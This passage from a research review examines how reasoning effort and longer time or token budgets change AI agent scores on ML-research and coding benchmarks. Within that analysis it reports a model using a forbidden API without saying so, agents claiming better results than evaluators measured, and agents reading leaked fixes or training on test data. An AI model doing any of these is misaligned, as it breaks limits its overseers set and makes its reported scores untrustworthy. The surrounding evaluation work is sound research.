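| GPT-5.1 Codex Max | High | 17.2 ± 0.8 | 1.89 million | 5 h 29 min |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Medium | 13.8 ± 0.8 | 10.6 million | 53 min |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | High | 17.8 ± 3.6 | 29.1 million | 1 h 39 min |

Here the number after ± is a standard deviation over three runs. It describes how much single runs differ, unlike the standard errors in the earlier MLE-bench table. To check whether two averages *m₁* and *m₂* differ by more than luck would produce, one divides their difference by its standard error:

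t = (m₁ − m₂) / √( s₁²/3 + s₂²/3 ),

where *s₁* and *s₂* are the standard deviations. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if effort made no difference, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. Three runs give only a rough idea of the spread, so *t* has to exceed about 3 or 4 here, compared with about 2 in a large sample. Welch's t-test, which allows the two settings to have different spreads, gives these results:

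| Comparison | Change in score | t (absolute) | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, medium to high (deviation 2.5) | −2.5 | 1.6 | 0.22 |
| GPT-5.1, medium to high (deviation 8.3) | −2.5 | 0.5 | 0.65 |
| GPT-5.1, low to medium (deviation 2.5) | +4.2 | 2.9 | 0.10 |
| GPT-5.1, low to high | +1.7 | 3.2 | 0.05 |
| GPT-5.3, medium to high | +4.0 | 1.9 | 0.19 |

The fall for GPT-5.1 and the rise for GPT-5.3 could both be due to chance. The comparison closest to the usual threshold for statistical significance is between low and high effort for GPT-5.1, which scored higher at high effort.

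Rank and colleagues give two standard deviations for the GPT-5.1 medium runs, 2.5 in their main results and 8.3 in their effort comparison. The smaller figure is more plausible, since no other agent in the main results has an overall deviation above 4.5. The conclusion is the same with either figure, but it depends on the medium runs varying a good deal. If their deviation had been 0.4, as it was for the low-effort runs, the same fall would have had a p-value of about 0.02.

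The test is also too weak to rule out a real effect. With three runs per setting and a standard deviation of 2.5 points in each, a difference must reach about 5.7 points, more than a third of GPT-5.1's score at low effort, to be statistically significant at the 0.05 level.

Function calling accounts for about 2.3 points of GPT-5.3's 4.0-point gain after weighting. The model's score on that target rose from 14.8% to 45.5%. Function-calling scores also vary more than those on any other target, with a standard deviation of 38 points at high effort. Scores on health advice fell slightly.

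### Up to six settings on ten research repositories

*AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared more settings on a wider range of research work. Each of its ten repositories contains a working training algorithm or a method for modifying a trained model, which the agent is asked to improve. The agent has four hours on one GPU and can test its ideas with an approximate measure that takes little compute. The evaluators then run its code from scratch for up to 12 hours and score the resulting model. A score of 0.1 means the agent matched the original algorithm, and 1.0 is the best value the metric allows.

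Three GPT-5.6 models ran in Codex at six effort levels, and two Claude models ran in Claude Code at five. Each model attempted each repository once at each effort level.

| Model | None | Low | Medium | High | Xhigh | Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.126 | 0.198 | 0.144 | 0.235 | 0.195 | 0.245 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.065 | 0.109 | 0.135 | 0.129 | 0.144 | 0.228 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.091 | 0.079 | 0.124 | 0.119 | 0.147 | 0.139 |
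| Average of the three | 0.094 | 0.129 | 0.134 | 0.161 | 0.162 | 0.204 |
| Same average without RAGEN | 0.097 | 0.107 | 0.145 | 0.137 | 0.154 | 0.153 |
| Claude Opus 5 | – | 0.272 | 0.288 | 0.278 | 0.190 | 0.225 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | – | 0.099 | 0.109 | 0.216 | 0.137 | 0.163 |

The average score for the GPT-5.6 models rises with each increase in reasoning effort and roughly doubles from none to max. Across all the models, Chi and colleagues estimate a gap of 0.102 between the lowest and highest levels, with a standard error of 0.027, so the overall trend is unlikely to be due to chance. But no single model improves at every step. Opus 5 does best at medium and Sonnet 5 at high.

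One repository, RAGEN, strongly affects these scores. It trains a small model to act over several turns, and agents tended either to solve the task almost completely or to make little progress. Eight of the 29 combinations of model and setting scored above 0.85 on it, one scored 0.51, and the rest scored 0.21 or less. A single success can therefore raise a ten-task average by as much as 0.09. Without RAGEN, the rise for the GPT-5.6 models shrinks by half, and most of the remaining rise comes between none and medium. Opus 5's apparent peak at medium also disappears, because its average on the other nine repositories is highest at max (0.231, compared with 0.209 at medium).

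Some of the remaining rise comes from agents submitting a usable model more often. At no effort, 6 of the 30 attempts by GPT-5.6 models produced no model that the evaluators could score, compared with 1 of 30 at max effort. Without RAGEN and these failures, the average score still rises, but only from 0.119 to 0.153. This adjustment is rough because the failures occur on different repositories at different settings.

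Agents also ran more experiments at higher effort settings. In Codex, the typical number of evaluations an agent ran in its four hours rose from 4 at the "none" setting to 16 at "max", and the typical cost per task rose from $1.69 to $34.60. The gain therefore can't be attributed to thinking alone.

### Tasks that are too easy or too hard

An average over many tasks can hide an effect of effort because some tasks are too easy or too hard to show one. If an agent solves a task every time at low effort, high effort can only match that score or lower it. A task that the agent fails at every setting also shows no effect.

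Suppose a benchmark has ten tasks, and an agent always solves six of them and never solves two. If more reasoning effort raises its success rate on the other two from 30% to 60%, the benchmark score rises only from 66% to 72%. If the agent already solved all ten every time, the score would stay at 100% even if high effort made the agent much better at harder tasks.

In Sun and colleagues' effort study, GPT-5.6-sol answered 96.7% of questions on a mathematics exam correctly at low effort, so no setting could add more than 3.3 points. Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines*, asked agents to rebuild 13 kinds of industrial software, and all eight models got full marks on two of them. Those two tasks can show differences in cost but not improvements in score.

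Research benchmark tasks can also be too hard to show a difference between effort settings. On AIME, the most heavily weighted target on PostTrainBench, the models that GPT-5.3 Codex trained scored 0.3% at medium effort and 0.6% at high. In AI4AI-Bench, all 28 scorable submissions for the repository that trains a coding model scored between 0.075 and 0.111, regardless of effort setting. Using tasks that the agent solves about half the time would make effort comparisons more sensitive.

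### Smaller comparisons

Results are also mixed in three other studies. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) compared high effort with no reasoning for three Claude models, and high with low effort for o4-mini, on a range of agent benchmarks. Higher effort did not improve accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons. If effort made no difference and there were no ties, the expected number would be about 18, so this is weak evidence that higher effort reduces accuracy. The 21 may include comparisons where accuracy stayed the same, although Sun and colleagues cite the result as showing that higher effort reduced accuracy in most runs.

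*An Experimental Design Approach to Evaluating Agentic AI's Autonomous Model Discovery* (2026) presents a planned experiment of 144 runs, 140 of them valid, in which the agents Claude Code and Codex had to find good statistical models. Reasoning effort most clearly affected the resources the agents used, while its effect on quality depended on the metric. Higher effort did not appear to make the agents' own reports more reliable. In 83% of Claude Code's runs and about half of Codex's, the agent reported a better result on one metric than the evaluators measured, although the two agents had validated their models in different ways.

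*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) gives the most favourable account of high effort. In this study, Claude Opus 4.8 worked for days on open research questions. In two trial runs without reasoning, the agents skimmed the literature, wrote papers that were hard to follow and stopped well before the deadline. The main runs, at extra-high effort, had better literature reviews and writing but the same main failures. The study used extra-high rather than max because agents at max often ran out of time. The comparison is closer to an informed impression than a measurement because it rests on two papers and no repeated runs.

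### Context compaction

Rank and colleagues suspect that GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored lower at high effort because of context compaction. High-effort runs used almost twice as many tokens as medium-effort runs. The model's context window holds 400,000 tokens, so if each token enters the window once, a medium-effort run fills it about 2.4 times and a high-effort run about 4.7 times. Each compaction may drop the record of a failed experiment, a file location or a rule.

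In one run that Rank and colleagues describe, GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted after about two and a half hours that it was not allowed to generate training data with OpenAI's API. Around hour seven, after several failed training attempts, it used the API to generate data anyway, without mentioning the rule. Rank and colleagues think the rule had probably dropped out of the model's context.

This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it. They don't report how often each run compacted its context or whether runs with more compactions scored lower. GPT-5.3 Codex also used 2.8 times as many tokens at high effort as at medium, yet it scored higher. The fall in GPT-5.1's score may also be due to chance.

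Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026), in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, tested compaction directly on MLE-bench. They ran GLM 5.2 in a simple coding scaffold on ten competitions, four times each with its full context of a million tokens and four times each with a limit of 64,000. Under the limit, the scaffold compacted the context an average of 9.5 times per run and removed about 76% of it each time. The model won medals in 23 of 40 runs (57.5%) with the full context and 20 of 40 (50.0%) with the shorter one. The 95% intervals, 42% to 72% and 35% to 65%, overlap heavily.

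Frequent compaction may therefore do some harm, but half of the 40 runs with the short context still earned a medal, and those runs averaged about three compactions before first reaching one. Going from two or three compactions to four or five, as GPT-5.1 may have done, seems unlikely to cause a large fall by itself, though a different model or a worse summary could change that.

### Thinking time and experiment time

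Brilliantov and colleagues ran DeepSeek V4 Flash at two effort settings on the same ten MLE-bench competitions, with 24 hours per run. They used MLEvolve, a scaffold that searches through a tree of training scripts much as AIDE does, and found that long thinking used up experiment time.

| | Medium effort | Max effort |
|---|---|---|
| Median thinking per call (characters) | 7,069 | 37,124 |
| Scripts completed per run | 62.8 | 18.5 |
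| Share of scripts that failed | 62% | 61% |
| Average percentile on the human leaderboard | 53.1 | 42.6 |
| Medal rate | 25.0% | 0% |

At max effort, the agent completed one script every 78 minutes on average, compared with one every 23 minutes at medium. Scripts were no less likely to fail at max effort. Medium effort did better on both percentiles and medal rates. The percentiles use the best submission in each run, selected by test score, while the medal rates use the submission the agent chose itself.

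This is better evidence of harm than the PostTrainBench result, because the number of completed scripts shows how the loss could have happened. But it covers only one model in one scaffold, and Brilliantov and colleagues kept max effort for the other models they ran in MLEvolve. They also ran the models on their own servers, and the same thinking would have taken less of the 24 hours on faster ones.

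Liu and colleagues saw a similar problem in software work. A single turn by GLM-5.3 flash could take up to half an hour, and 4 of its 13 runs hit a three-hour limit. No run by any other model reached its limit.

GPT-5.1's high-effort runs on PostTrainBench ended after about five and a half of their ten hours, so lack of time does not explain its lower score. AI4AI-Bench agents even ran more experiments at higher effort. The scaffold may partly explain the difference. MLEvolve makes many separate calls and has to wait for the model to think each time before it gets another script. In Codex, the agent decides how many tests to run, and higher effort may make it more thorough.

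### Thinking in place of acting, and distraction

More thinking can also lead an agent to act less. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) covers teamwork rather than machine learning research. High effort raised the scores of five of the six models by 2.7 to 5.7 points but lowered Kimi K3.1 Pro's by 3.7. In some tasks, which tested initiative, the shared workspace contained a problem that was nobody's responsibility. On 28 of these tasks, Kimi could do the work alone at both settings, but it passed 52% of runs at default effort and only 27% at high effort.

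At high effort, Kimi wrote 26% more tokens per run on these tasks but made 54 tool calls instead of 89. It focused on its assigned task and read less of the workspace, so it missed the problem. A research agent could fail the same way by reasoning at length about why a model performs badly without looking at the data. The results for the other five models suggest that only some models behave this way at high effort.

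In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) found that longer reasoning can make answers worse even when the model has no tools and no time limit. In one test, they told models that someone had an apple and an orange, added irrelevant mathematical statements, and asked how many fruits there were. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no thinking, but its accuracy fell to around 85–90% as its reasoning grew longer. In its chains of thought, the model often reached the simple answer and then went back to the irrelevant details.

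In another test, which resembles a data science problem, the models had to predict students' grades from several features, only some of which were useful. With more reasoning, some models moved away from a sensible first guess and relied more on features that looked relevant but weren't. Giving them a few solved examples largely fixed this. An agent on MLE-bench has thousands of labelled examples and can check a feature against them, so it should be less prone to this error.

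The size of the harm from longer reasoning depended on how Gema and colleagues measured it. In one setup, they asked for different amounts of reasoning. In the other, they set no budget, sampled five answers to each question, and compared the shorter ones with the longer ones. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on the fruit question with five distractions fell from 70% to 30% in the second setup, but the first did not show this pattern. A model that is already confused may write more, so a link between long reasoning and wrong answers, here or in long agent runs, does not prove that the length caused the errors.

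Gema and colleagues designed these tasks to expose failures, and they found no such decline on ordinary arithmetic benchmarks. The models they tested date from 2025. The results show that extra thinking can hurt, but they are weak evidence of how often it hurts a current agent doing research.

### The cost of each additional task solved

Sun and colleagues provide better data on cost, though for software engineering and terminal work rather than machine learning research. Part of their October 2026 study uses DeepSWE, a set of 113 long programming tasks, with four runs per task at each setting. They estimated the results when an agent gets one fresh retry if a reliable test shows that its first attempt failed. The table below gives the share of tasks solved and the average cost per task. "Low" and "high" mean the low and xhigh settings, except for GLM-5.2, where they mean high and max.

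| Model | Low, then low | Low, then high | High, then high |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 2.8%, $0.03 | 57.1%, $0.31 | 70.6%, $0.43 |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 34.7%, $0.61 | 64.6%, $1.69 | 72.0%, $2.38 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59.6%, $1.69 | 76.8%, $3.80 | 79.9%, $6.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.8%, $3.81 | 59.0%, $10.99 | 64.2%, $17.61 |
| GLM-5.2 | 52.7%, $4.78 | 57.5%, $5.50 | 61.5%, $6.14 |

Dividing the increase in cost per task by the increase in the share of tasks solved gives the cost of each additional task solved. For GPT-5.6-sol, using high effort only for the retry adds $2.11 per task and raises the share solved by 17.2 percentage points, or about $12 per additional task solved. Using high effort for the first attempt as well adds another $2.25 per task but only 3.1 points, or about $73 per additional task solved. For Claude Sonnet 5, the same two changes cost about $47 and $127 per additional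 task solved.

The price rises so steeply because high effort also costs more on tasks that low effort would have solved. GPT-5.6-sol's average cost rose from $0.27 at low to $1.24 at xhigh on the tasks it solved at every setting in SWE-Bench Pro, another software benchmark. High effort is good value, however, for GPT-5.6-luna, which solves almost nothing at low effort. Each additional solution costs less than a dollar at either step.

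Saving high effort for the retry only works if the agent or its user can tell whether the first attempt failed. Software tasks often come with tests that show this. PostTrainBench's evaluation script could do the same, but on the original MLE-bench an agent would have only its own validation score to go by.

Higher effort can also raise a score by making an agent more likely to find a leaked answer. In the original version of SWE-Bench Pro, some repositories contained the official fix in their history. GPT-5.6-sol read that fix on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at xhigh, and its success rate rose from 61.4% to 77.3%. After Sun and colleagues removed the history and restricted internet access, it solved 59.1% at both settings. Other models still scored higher with more effort in the corrected version, such as DeepSeek V4 Flash, which rose from 54.5% at low to 72.7% at max.

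These last figures come from single runs on 44 tasks, so their exact sizes are uncertain. Agents on PostTrainBench have internet access, and some trained on test data. Anyone comparing effort settings there would need to check whether high effort helps agents train models better or just find the test answers more often.

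## Scores when the agent may work longer

A longer run gives an agent time for more experiments. On PostTrainBench, an agent whose training jobs take two hours can finish at most five in the standard ten hours, and it can use each result to choose the next job. With 20 hours, it could finish up to ten, or try a job too large for the original limit. It could also fix parts of its submission that it had rushed.

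An agent benefits from extra time only if it keeps working, and many agents stop hours before the time limit. Those that continue usually make most of their progress early.

### Agents that stop early

Chan and colleagues told their MLE-bench agents to use the full 24 hours to maximize their scores, but agents in the general-purpose scaffolds MLAB and OpenHands tended to end their runs early, sometimes within the first few minutes. AIDE keeps prompting the model for improvements until it reaches the time or node limit. This may be part of why GPT-4o won so many more medals in AIDE than in the others, although Weco AI also designed AIDE specifically for Kaggle competitions.

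Agents still often stopped early on PostTrainBench in 2026. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Codex typically finished within two or three of their ten hours, and GPT-5.2, one of the best agents on the benchmark, also left much of its time unused. Many Qwen3 Max runs ended after 30 minutes to three hours without producing a valid model. Claude Opus 4.5 tracked its time more closely, regularly running a script that shows how much remains.

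Rank and colleagues also tried raising the limit to 20 hours, but they abandoned the experiment because the agents often stopped well before even ten hours.

Within each scaffold, agents that ran longer tended to score higher, and Rank and colleagues suggest that encouraging agents to use all their time could improve results. But this trend comes from comparing different models. A better model may both score higher and find more that is worth doing. If so, forcing a weaker model to continue would achieve little. GPT-5.1 Codex Max worked for almost an hour and a half longer at high effort than at medium, but its score did not improve. Testing whether persistence itself helps requires making a model that stops early keep working.

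### Making agents continue on PaperBench

Starace and colleagues made agents work longer on PaperBench in 2025 with a scaffold called IterativeAgent. Unlike their basic scaffold, it prevents the model from ending the run before the full 12 hours are up and encourages the model to work on one small part at a time.

| Model | Basic scaffold | IterativeAgent | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1, high effort | 13.2 ± 0.3% | 24.4 ± 0.7% | +11.2 |
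| o3-mini, high effort | 2.6 ± 0.2% | 8.5 ± 0.8% | +5.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 21.0 ± 0.8% | 16.1 ± 0.1% | −4.9 |

o1's replication score almost doubled and o3-mini's more than tripled, while Claude's fell by almost a quarter. All three changes are several times larger than their standard errors. Claude had led o1 by 7.8 points in the basic scaffold and now trailed it by 8.3.

Claude was the only model that did not often quit early in the basic scaffold, so it had the least to gain from a rule against quitting. That would explain a small gain, but not a five-point drop. Starace and colleagues attribute the drop to the new prompts, which they think suit OpenAI's reasoning models better. They suspect Claude might have beaten o1 again if they had kept the basic scaffold and removed only the option to stop.

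They did not run that version, so we don't know how much of o1's 11-point gain came from the extra hours and how much from the prompts. The result does show that o1's original 13.2% understated what it could do in 12 hours. The basic scores alone would have suggested that the best conventional model was well ahead of the best reasoning model at replicating papers.

### How o1 and human researchers progressed over time

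Starace and colleagues also ran o1 in IterativeAgent for 36 hours. Its average score was 26.0 ± 0.3%, so tripling the time added 1.6 points.

The researchers compared o1's progress with that of eight people who held or were studying for a PhD in machine learning. Three people worked independently on each of four papers, in most cases with a GPU like the agent's. They worked part-time for up to four weeks and logged their hours, including time when experiments ran unattended. After the first week, only the person with the best attempt at each paper continued. The researchers graded snapshots of o1's work at 1, 3, 6, 12 and 36 hours and compared them with the human submissions at various points.

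o1 was ahead at first. It wrote a lot of code in the first hour, while the human scores rose slowly, perhaps because people were still reading the paper. After that hour o1's score mostly levelled off. The humans kept improving and overtook it after about 24 hours. On the three papers that people worked on for 48 hours, they reached 41.4%, compared with 26.6% for o1.

The difference in how the two scores change over time is more informative than the size of this gap. The human score is the best of three attempts, while the o1 score is an average over three. People could also use ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot, and think about the paper between sessions without logging the time. These conditions favour the humans, but they don't explain why o1 gained so little after the first hour, when it had 35 more available.

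The graders allowed up to 12 hours for each submission's reproduction script, but the scripts from o1 and the other agents took an average of 5.5 minutes. Many of the experiments in the original papers needed far more computation than that, so the agents seem to have submitted small experiments or none at all, even when they had most of a day left to run larger ones.

### GPT-4o with 100 hours on MLE-bench

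Chan and colleagues gave GPT-4o 100 hours per competition in AIDE instead of 24 and raised the node limit tenfold, to 5,000. Its medal rate rose from 8.7% in the standard setup to 11.8%. GPT-4o earned a large share of its medals in the first couple of hours and the rest more slowly.

The paper gives no standard error for the 100-hour result. Its experiments used three passes by default, and two other three-pass experiments with GPT-4o had standard errors of 1.0 and 2.0 points. With an error of that size, the true gain could be anywhere from almost nothing to six or seven points, compared with the measured 3.1.

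The medal count sometimes fell from one hour to the next. AIDE chooses solutions by validation score, so it can replace one with a later script that does worse on the test set. A longer run produces more scripts, which gives AIDE more chances both to find a good solution and to make this mistake.

GPT-4o did about as well without a GPU as with two. It won medals in 9.1 ± 1.0% of attempts with no GPU and 10.2 ± 2.0% with two, and the researchers found no attempt to use the second GPU in the logs they checked. Computing power therefore probably didn't limit GPT-4o's score, and the extra hours helped mainly by letting it write and test more scripts.

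### Time limits on PostTrainBench

In PostTrainBench, Rank and colleagues tested newer models and gave agents different time limits instead of grading snapshots of one long run. An agent with a one-hour limit can plan for one hour, so it may score higher than an agent on a ten-hour run would if graded after one hour.

With one hour, agents scored about 10–12%, compared with 7.5% for the untrained base models. Scores rose steadily with longer limits, but Claude Opus 4.5 levelled off at around five hours, while GPT-5.1 Codex Max was still improving at ten. In the main ten-hour experiments, Opus 4.5 scored 17.1 ± 4.5% and GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 19.7 ± 2.5% (mean ± standard deviation between runs). Because Opus 4.5's scores vary so much, a slow rise after the fifth hour would be hard to detect.

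The early gains are also easier to make than they look. Rank and colleagues point out that base models often fail these tests because they give answers in the wrong format, which a short round of training can fix. Showing the base models a few solved examples in the prompt raises their average to 18.1% without any training. Agents with a one-hour limit scored well below that, and the two models given ten hours came close to it. The extra time may therefore have mostly helped them finish teaching the format. Getting near the 51.1% that the developers' own post-trained models score would probably take harder methods, such as reinforcement learning or learning from a stronger model's outputs, and these need more time per experiment.

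### The AI Security Institute's test of larger token budgets

In June 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published the most thorough study of longer runs. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) examines how scores change when agents may use far more tokens than evaluators normally allow.

None of their seven benchmarks tests machine learning research. The main experiment used five:

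- TerminalBench 2.0, with 86 tasks at a computer's command line.
- SWE-Bench Pro, with 100 software engineering tasks.
- FrontierMath, with 12 very hard mathematics problems.
- HealthBench Hard, with 100 medical conversations.
- Humanity's Last Exam, with 100 expert-level questions from many fields.

Six models attempted all five, three from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three from OpenAI (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4). The researchers added earlier data on a partly different group of models from two cybersecurity tests: a set of 71 hacking puzzles and a long simulated attack called The Last Ones.

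All the models in the main experiment ran at high effort in the same simple scaffold, with up to 16,000 thinking tokens per call. The scaffold compacted the context whenever it passed 130,000 tokens. Each run had a limit of 5 to 30 million tokens, depending on the benchmark. An agent could submit up to 999 answers in a run, but the run ended if another language model judged at least three answers in a row to be equivalent. Each model attempted each task five times with feedback on whether its answers were right and five times without.

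To show how scores grow with the budget, McFadyen and colleagues calculated

score(t) = (1/N) × Σ sᵢ × 1(κᵢ ≤ t),

where *N* is the number of runs, *sᵢ* is the best score that run *i* ever achieved, and *κᵢ* is the number of tokens it had used when it first achieved it. The last factor is 1 once the run has reached that point and 0 before. On a pass-or-fail benchmark, this is the share of runs that had submitted at least one right answer within *t* tokens.

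This score can never fall, because a right answer still counts even if the agent later replaces it with a wrong one. It therefore gives more credit than the MLE-bench test, which graded only the solution that AIDE preferred at each hour. When the researchers counted only the first or last answer of each run without feedback, scores were lower on most benchmarks. HealthBench scores dropped most, because models often gave a good answer and then made it worse. SWE-Bench Pro scores did not change.

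The table compares each benchmark's usual budget with the larger one. Where the usual budget varies, the table uses the highest. The last column shows the average gain for each tenfold increase in tokens, calculated by dividing the total gain by the base-10 logarithm of the factor by which tokens increased.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
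|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro both gained little from the larger budget, but probably for different reasons. On TerminalBench, the usual budget is close to the larger one, and scores were still rising for all six models at 10 million tokens. On SWE-Bench Pro, scores barely changed even though the budget nearly doubled. The FrontierMath result is uncertain because it depends on only 12 problems, and gains differed widely between models.

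Scores on the hacking puzzles were also still rising for all ten models at 50 million tokens per run. In an earlier report on its cyber tests, AISI found that about 8% of tasks went unsolved until it raised the budget from 10 to 50 million tokens.

### When is a score still rising?

McFadyen and colleagues needed a rule for deciding whether a score had levelled off. They measured the rate of improvement at the end of the budget as

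g = [ y(cap) − y(cap/2) ] / log₁₀ 2,

where *y* is the score in percentage points and *cap* is the largest budget they tested. They treated a score as level if *g* was below 1 point per tenfold increase in tokens, which means a gain of less than about 0.3 points from the last doubling.

By this strict standard, o1 and GPT-4o had not levelled off in their longest runs. o1 gained 1.6 points on PaperBench between 12 and 36 hours, or 3.4 points per tenfold increase in time. GPT-4o gained 5.0 points per tenfold increase on MLE-bench. These figures use hours instead of tokens and are on different scales, so they can't be ranked against AISI's. People who disagree about whether agents "plateau" may still agree about the data, because o1's score looks flat on an ordinary graph of hours even though it was still rising slowly.

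If o1's score had kept rising by 3.4 points with each tenfold increase in working time, it would have needed tens of thousands of times its 36 hours to reach the 41.4% that people achieved on three of the papers in 48 hours.

### Repeated answers, with and without feedback

McFadyen and colleagues also measured how much an agent gains from submitting more than one answer. The table shows the average rise from the first answer to the best result of the run.

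| Benchmark | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | +9.3 | +25.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | +12.7 | +16.0 |
| HealthBench | +12.7 | +15.7 |
| TerminalBench | +8.4 | +12.4 |
| FrontierMath | +5.3 | +7.5 |

Agents improved on all five benchmarks even when the only response they received was a message that their answer had been saved. Feedback made a statistically clear difference only on Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro. On the exam, a model told that its answer is wrong can try another, and scores kept rising over the first 12 or 13 answers.

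On TerminalBench, feedback seemed to help agents decide when to change their approach. They reached 90% of their total gain by the fifth submission with feedback, but needed up to 14 submissions without it. On FrontierMath, HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro, most of the gain came within the first three or four answers.

Without feedback, most runs ended because the agent kept repeating itself. This happened in 94% of runs on FrontierMath and 92% on SWE-Bench Pro, while the rest ran out of tokens. On TerminalBench, a larger share of runs, 34.5%, used up the token budget. So an agent that cannot choose to stop may still run out of new things to try long before it runs out of tokens. Ending runs for repetition may have cut off a few agents that would have found something new, but it also avoided a lot of wasted computation.

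The study also compared one long run with several shorter runs that share the same budget. On TerminalBench, FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro, a single run did better than ten runs of a tenth the length until the total budget neared the maximum. The short runs did not get far enough. Newer models generally gained less from splitting the budget, and at the full 10 million tokens on FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 all did better with one long run. This is some of the best evidence that newer models can use a long run productively, because both approaches use the same number of tokens and the short runs count as a success if any one of the ten finds the answer.

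### Reach, efficiency and reliability

Newer models usually scored higher at large budgets. McFadyen and colleagues used the five main benchmarks and the hacking puzzles to divide this improvement into three parts.

*Reach* is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two runs. Newer models had higher reach on all six benchmarks, with the largest gains on FrontierMath and the hacking puzzles. On those two and TerminalBench, reach improved most on harder tasks.

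*Efficiency* is the number of output tokens a model needs for a task it can solve. Newer models needed fewer tokens on four benchmarks but showed no clear change on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam.

*Reliability* is the share of runs that succeed on tasks within the model's reach. It improved on every benchmark except HealthBench.

The researchers conclude that newer models score higher mainly because they solve more tasks, and do so more consistently, and less because they need fewer tokens. They found broadly the same pattern when they looked only at tasks that every model could solve. This comparison addresses the possibility that newer models also solve harder tasks, which take more tokens and could hide a gain in efficiency.

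The definitions of reach and reliability don't fully separate the two. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of solving a task in each run, which gives it a 26% chance of succeeding at least twice in five runs. If a newer model has a 50% chance per run, that rises to 81%. The task will probably count as newly within reach, although the older model could already solve it and the newer one is only more reliable. Some of the reported gain in reach is therefore probably a gain in reliability on hard tasks. This doesn't affect the finding about efficiency.

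If the same holds for machine learning research, a test with a small fixed budget could understate progress between models. A newer model might need as many tokens as an older one to finish a task, so both would fail under a tight limit. Only a longer run would show that the newer model can finish.

### How much of this applies to machine learning research?

TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro are the closest of AISI's benchmarks to machine learning research. On both, an agent runs code and reads the errors in an environment that keeps its files. Scores rose steadily with more tokens on one benchmark but hardly at all on the other, so the results don't clearly predict how much more tokens would help on machine learning research.

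AISI capped the agent's tokens, and its tasks do not depend on training jobs that take hours. On MLE-bench and PostTrainBench, by contrast, a larger budget has to include more hours and GPU time as well as more tokens.

The results on feedback seem more likely to carry over, because the machine learning benchmarks also differ in how much feedback they give. Agents on PostTrainBench can check their score at any time, those on the original MLE-bench have only their own validation score, and those on PaperBench get little indication of which parts of a replication are missing. Extra hours should therefore help most on PostTrainBench and least on PaperBench. o1's early plateau on PaperBench is consistent with this, but o1 may simply have plateaued because it was an early model that handled long tasks badly. Testing the idea would require running one model for a long time on both benchmarks.

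### Do small budgets understate what current models can do?

METR researchers think that scores often rise when agents are allowed to work longer. *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, a 2026 essay by the blogger joelbkr and METR colleagues, argues that agents should get an "adequate" budget. That means enough tokens for the score to level off or, if cost matters, for the agent to cost more than a person would on the same task.

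The essay draws partly on METR's experience with RE-Bench, where the researchers wrongly expected scores to level off as they added attempts. It then applies the argument to three other benchmarks. PostTrainBench agents often stop after two to four hours, and even a full ten-hour run costs far less than the professional post-training it is compared with. On PaperBench, people had four times as long as the agents. On WeirdML, a set of 19 unusual machine learning problems, a person would need a few hours per problem, which would cost hundreds of dollars, while agents cost a few dollars at most.

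The WeirdML example is the most convincing of the three because the budgets are so far apart. On PostTrainBench, the agents stopped with hours left, and the 20-hour trials show that a larger allowance alone would not have changed that, though a scaffold that keeps them working might. On PaperBench, the difference in time does not explain why people beat o1, since o1 gained so little from 36 hours. The essay accepts this about the models of early 2025 but claims that models from April 2026 could make much better use of a longer run. AISI's results make this plausible, but the essay does not test it.

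The essay concedes in a footnote that when a single agent keeps working on one RE-Bench task, its score typically levels off, even on a logarithmic time scale. The steady improvement came from adding separate attempts. joelbkr replies that a scaffold could run those attempts one after another and keep the best, so that a long run would match them. That works on RE-Bench, where the agent can usually see its true score, but PaperBench's rubric is hidden, so the agent would have to guess which attempt was best.

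AISI has published a second kind of evidence that usual budgets are too small for long tasks. It compared how long tasks take people with how many tokens agents use on them, across 211 software tasks from METR and 78 of its own cyber tasks. According to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*, a task that takes a person one minute takes an agent thousands of tokens, a one-hour task millions and a one-week task billions. So a task that takes a person 60 times as long may need about a thousand times as many tokens.

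A PaperBench replication takes an expert at least several days. If the relationship between expert time and token use in software and cyber tasks also held for research, an agent would need hundreds of millions of tokens or more for a replication. GPT-5.1 Codex Max used about a million in a typical PostTrainBench run. Because the relationship may not hold for research, this comparison is only a rough indication that current token budgets may be too small.

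There is little direct evidence from 2026 on whether newer models' scores still level off as they work longer on machine learning research. On PostTrainBench, Opus 4.5's scores leveled off within ten hours, but GPT-5.1 Codex Max's did not. Both models date from late 2025, and their developers have released several stronger ones since.

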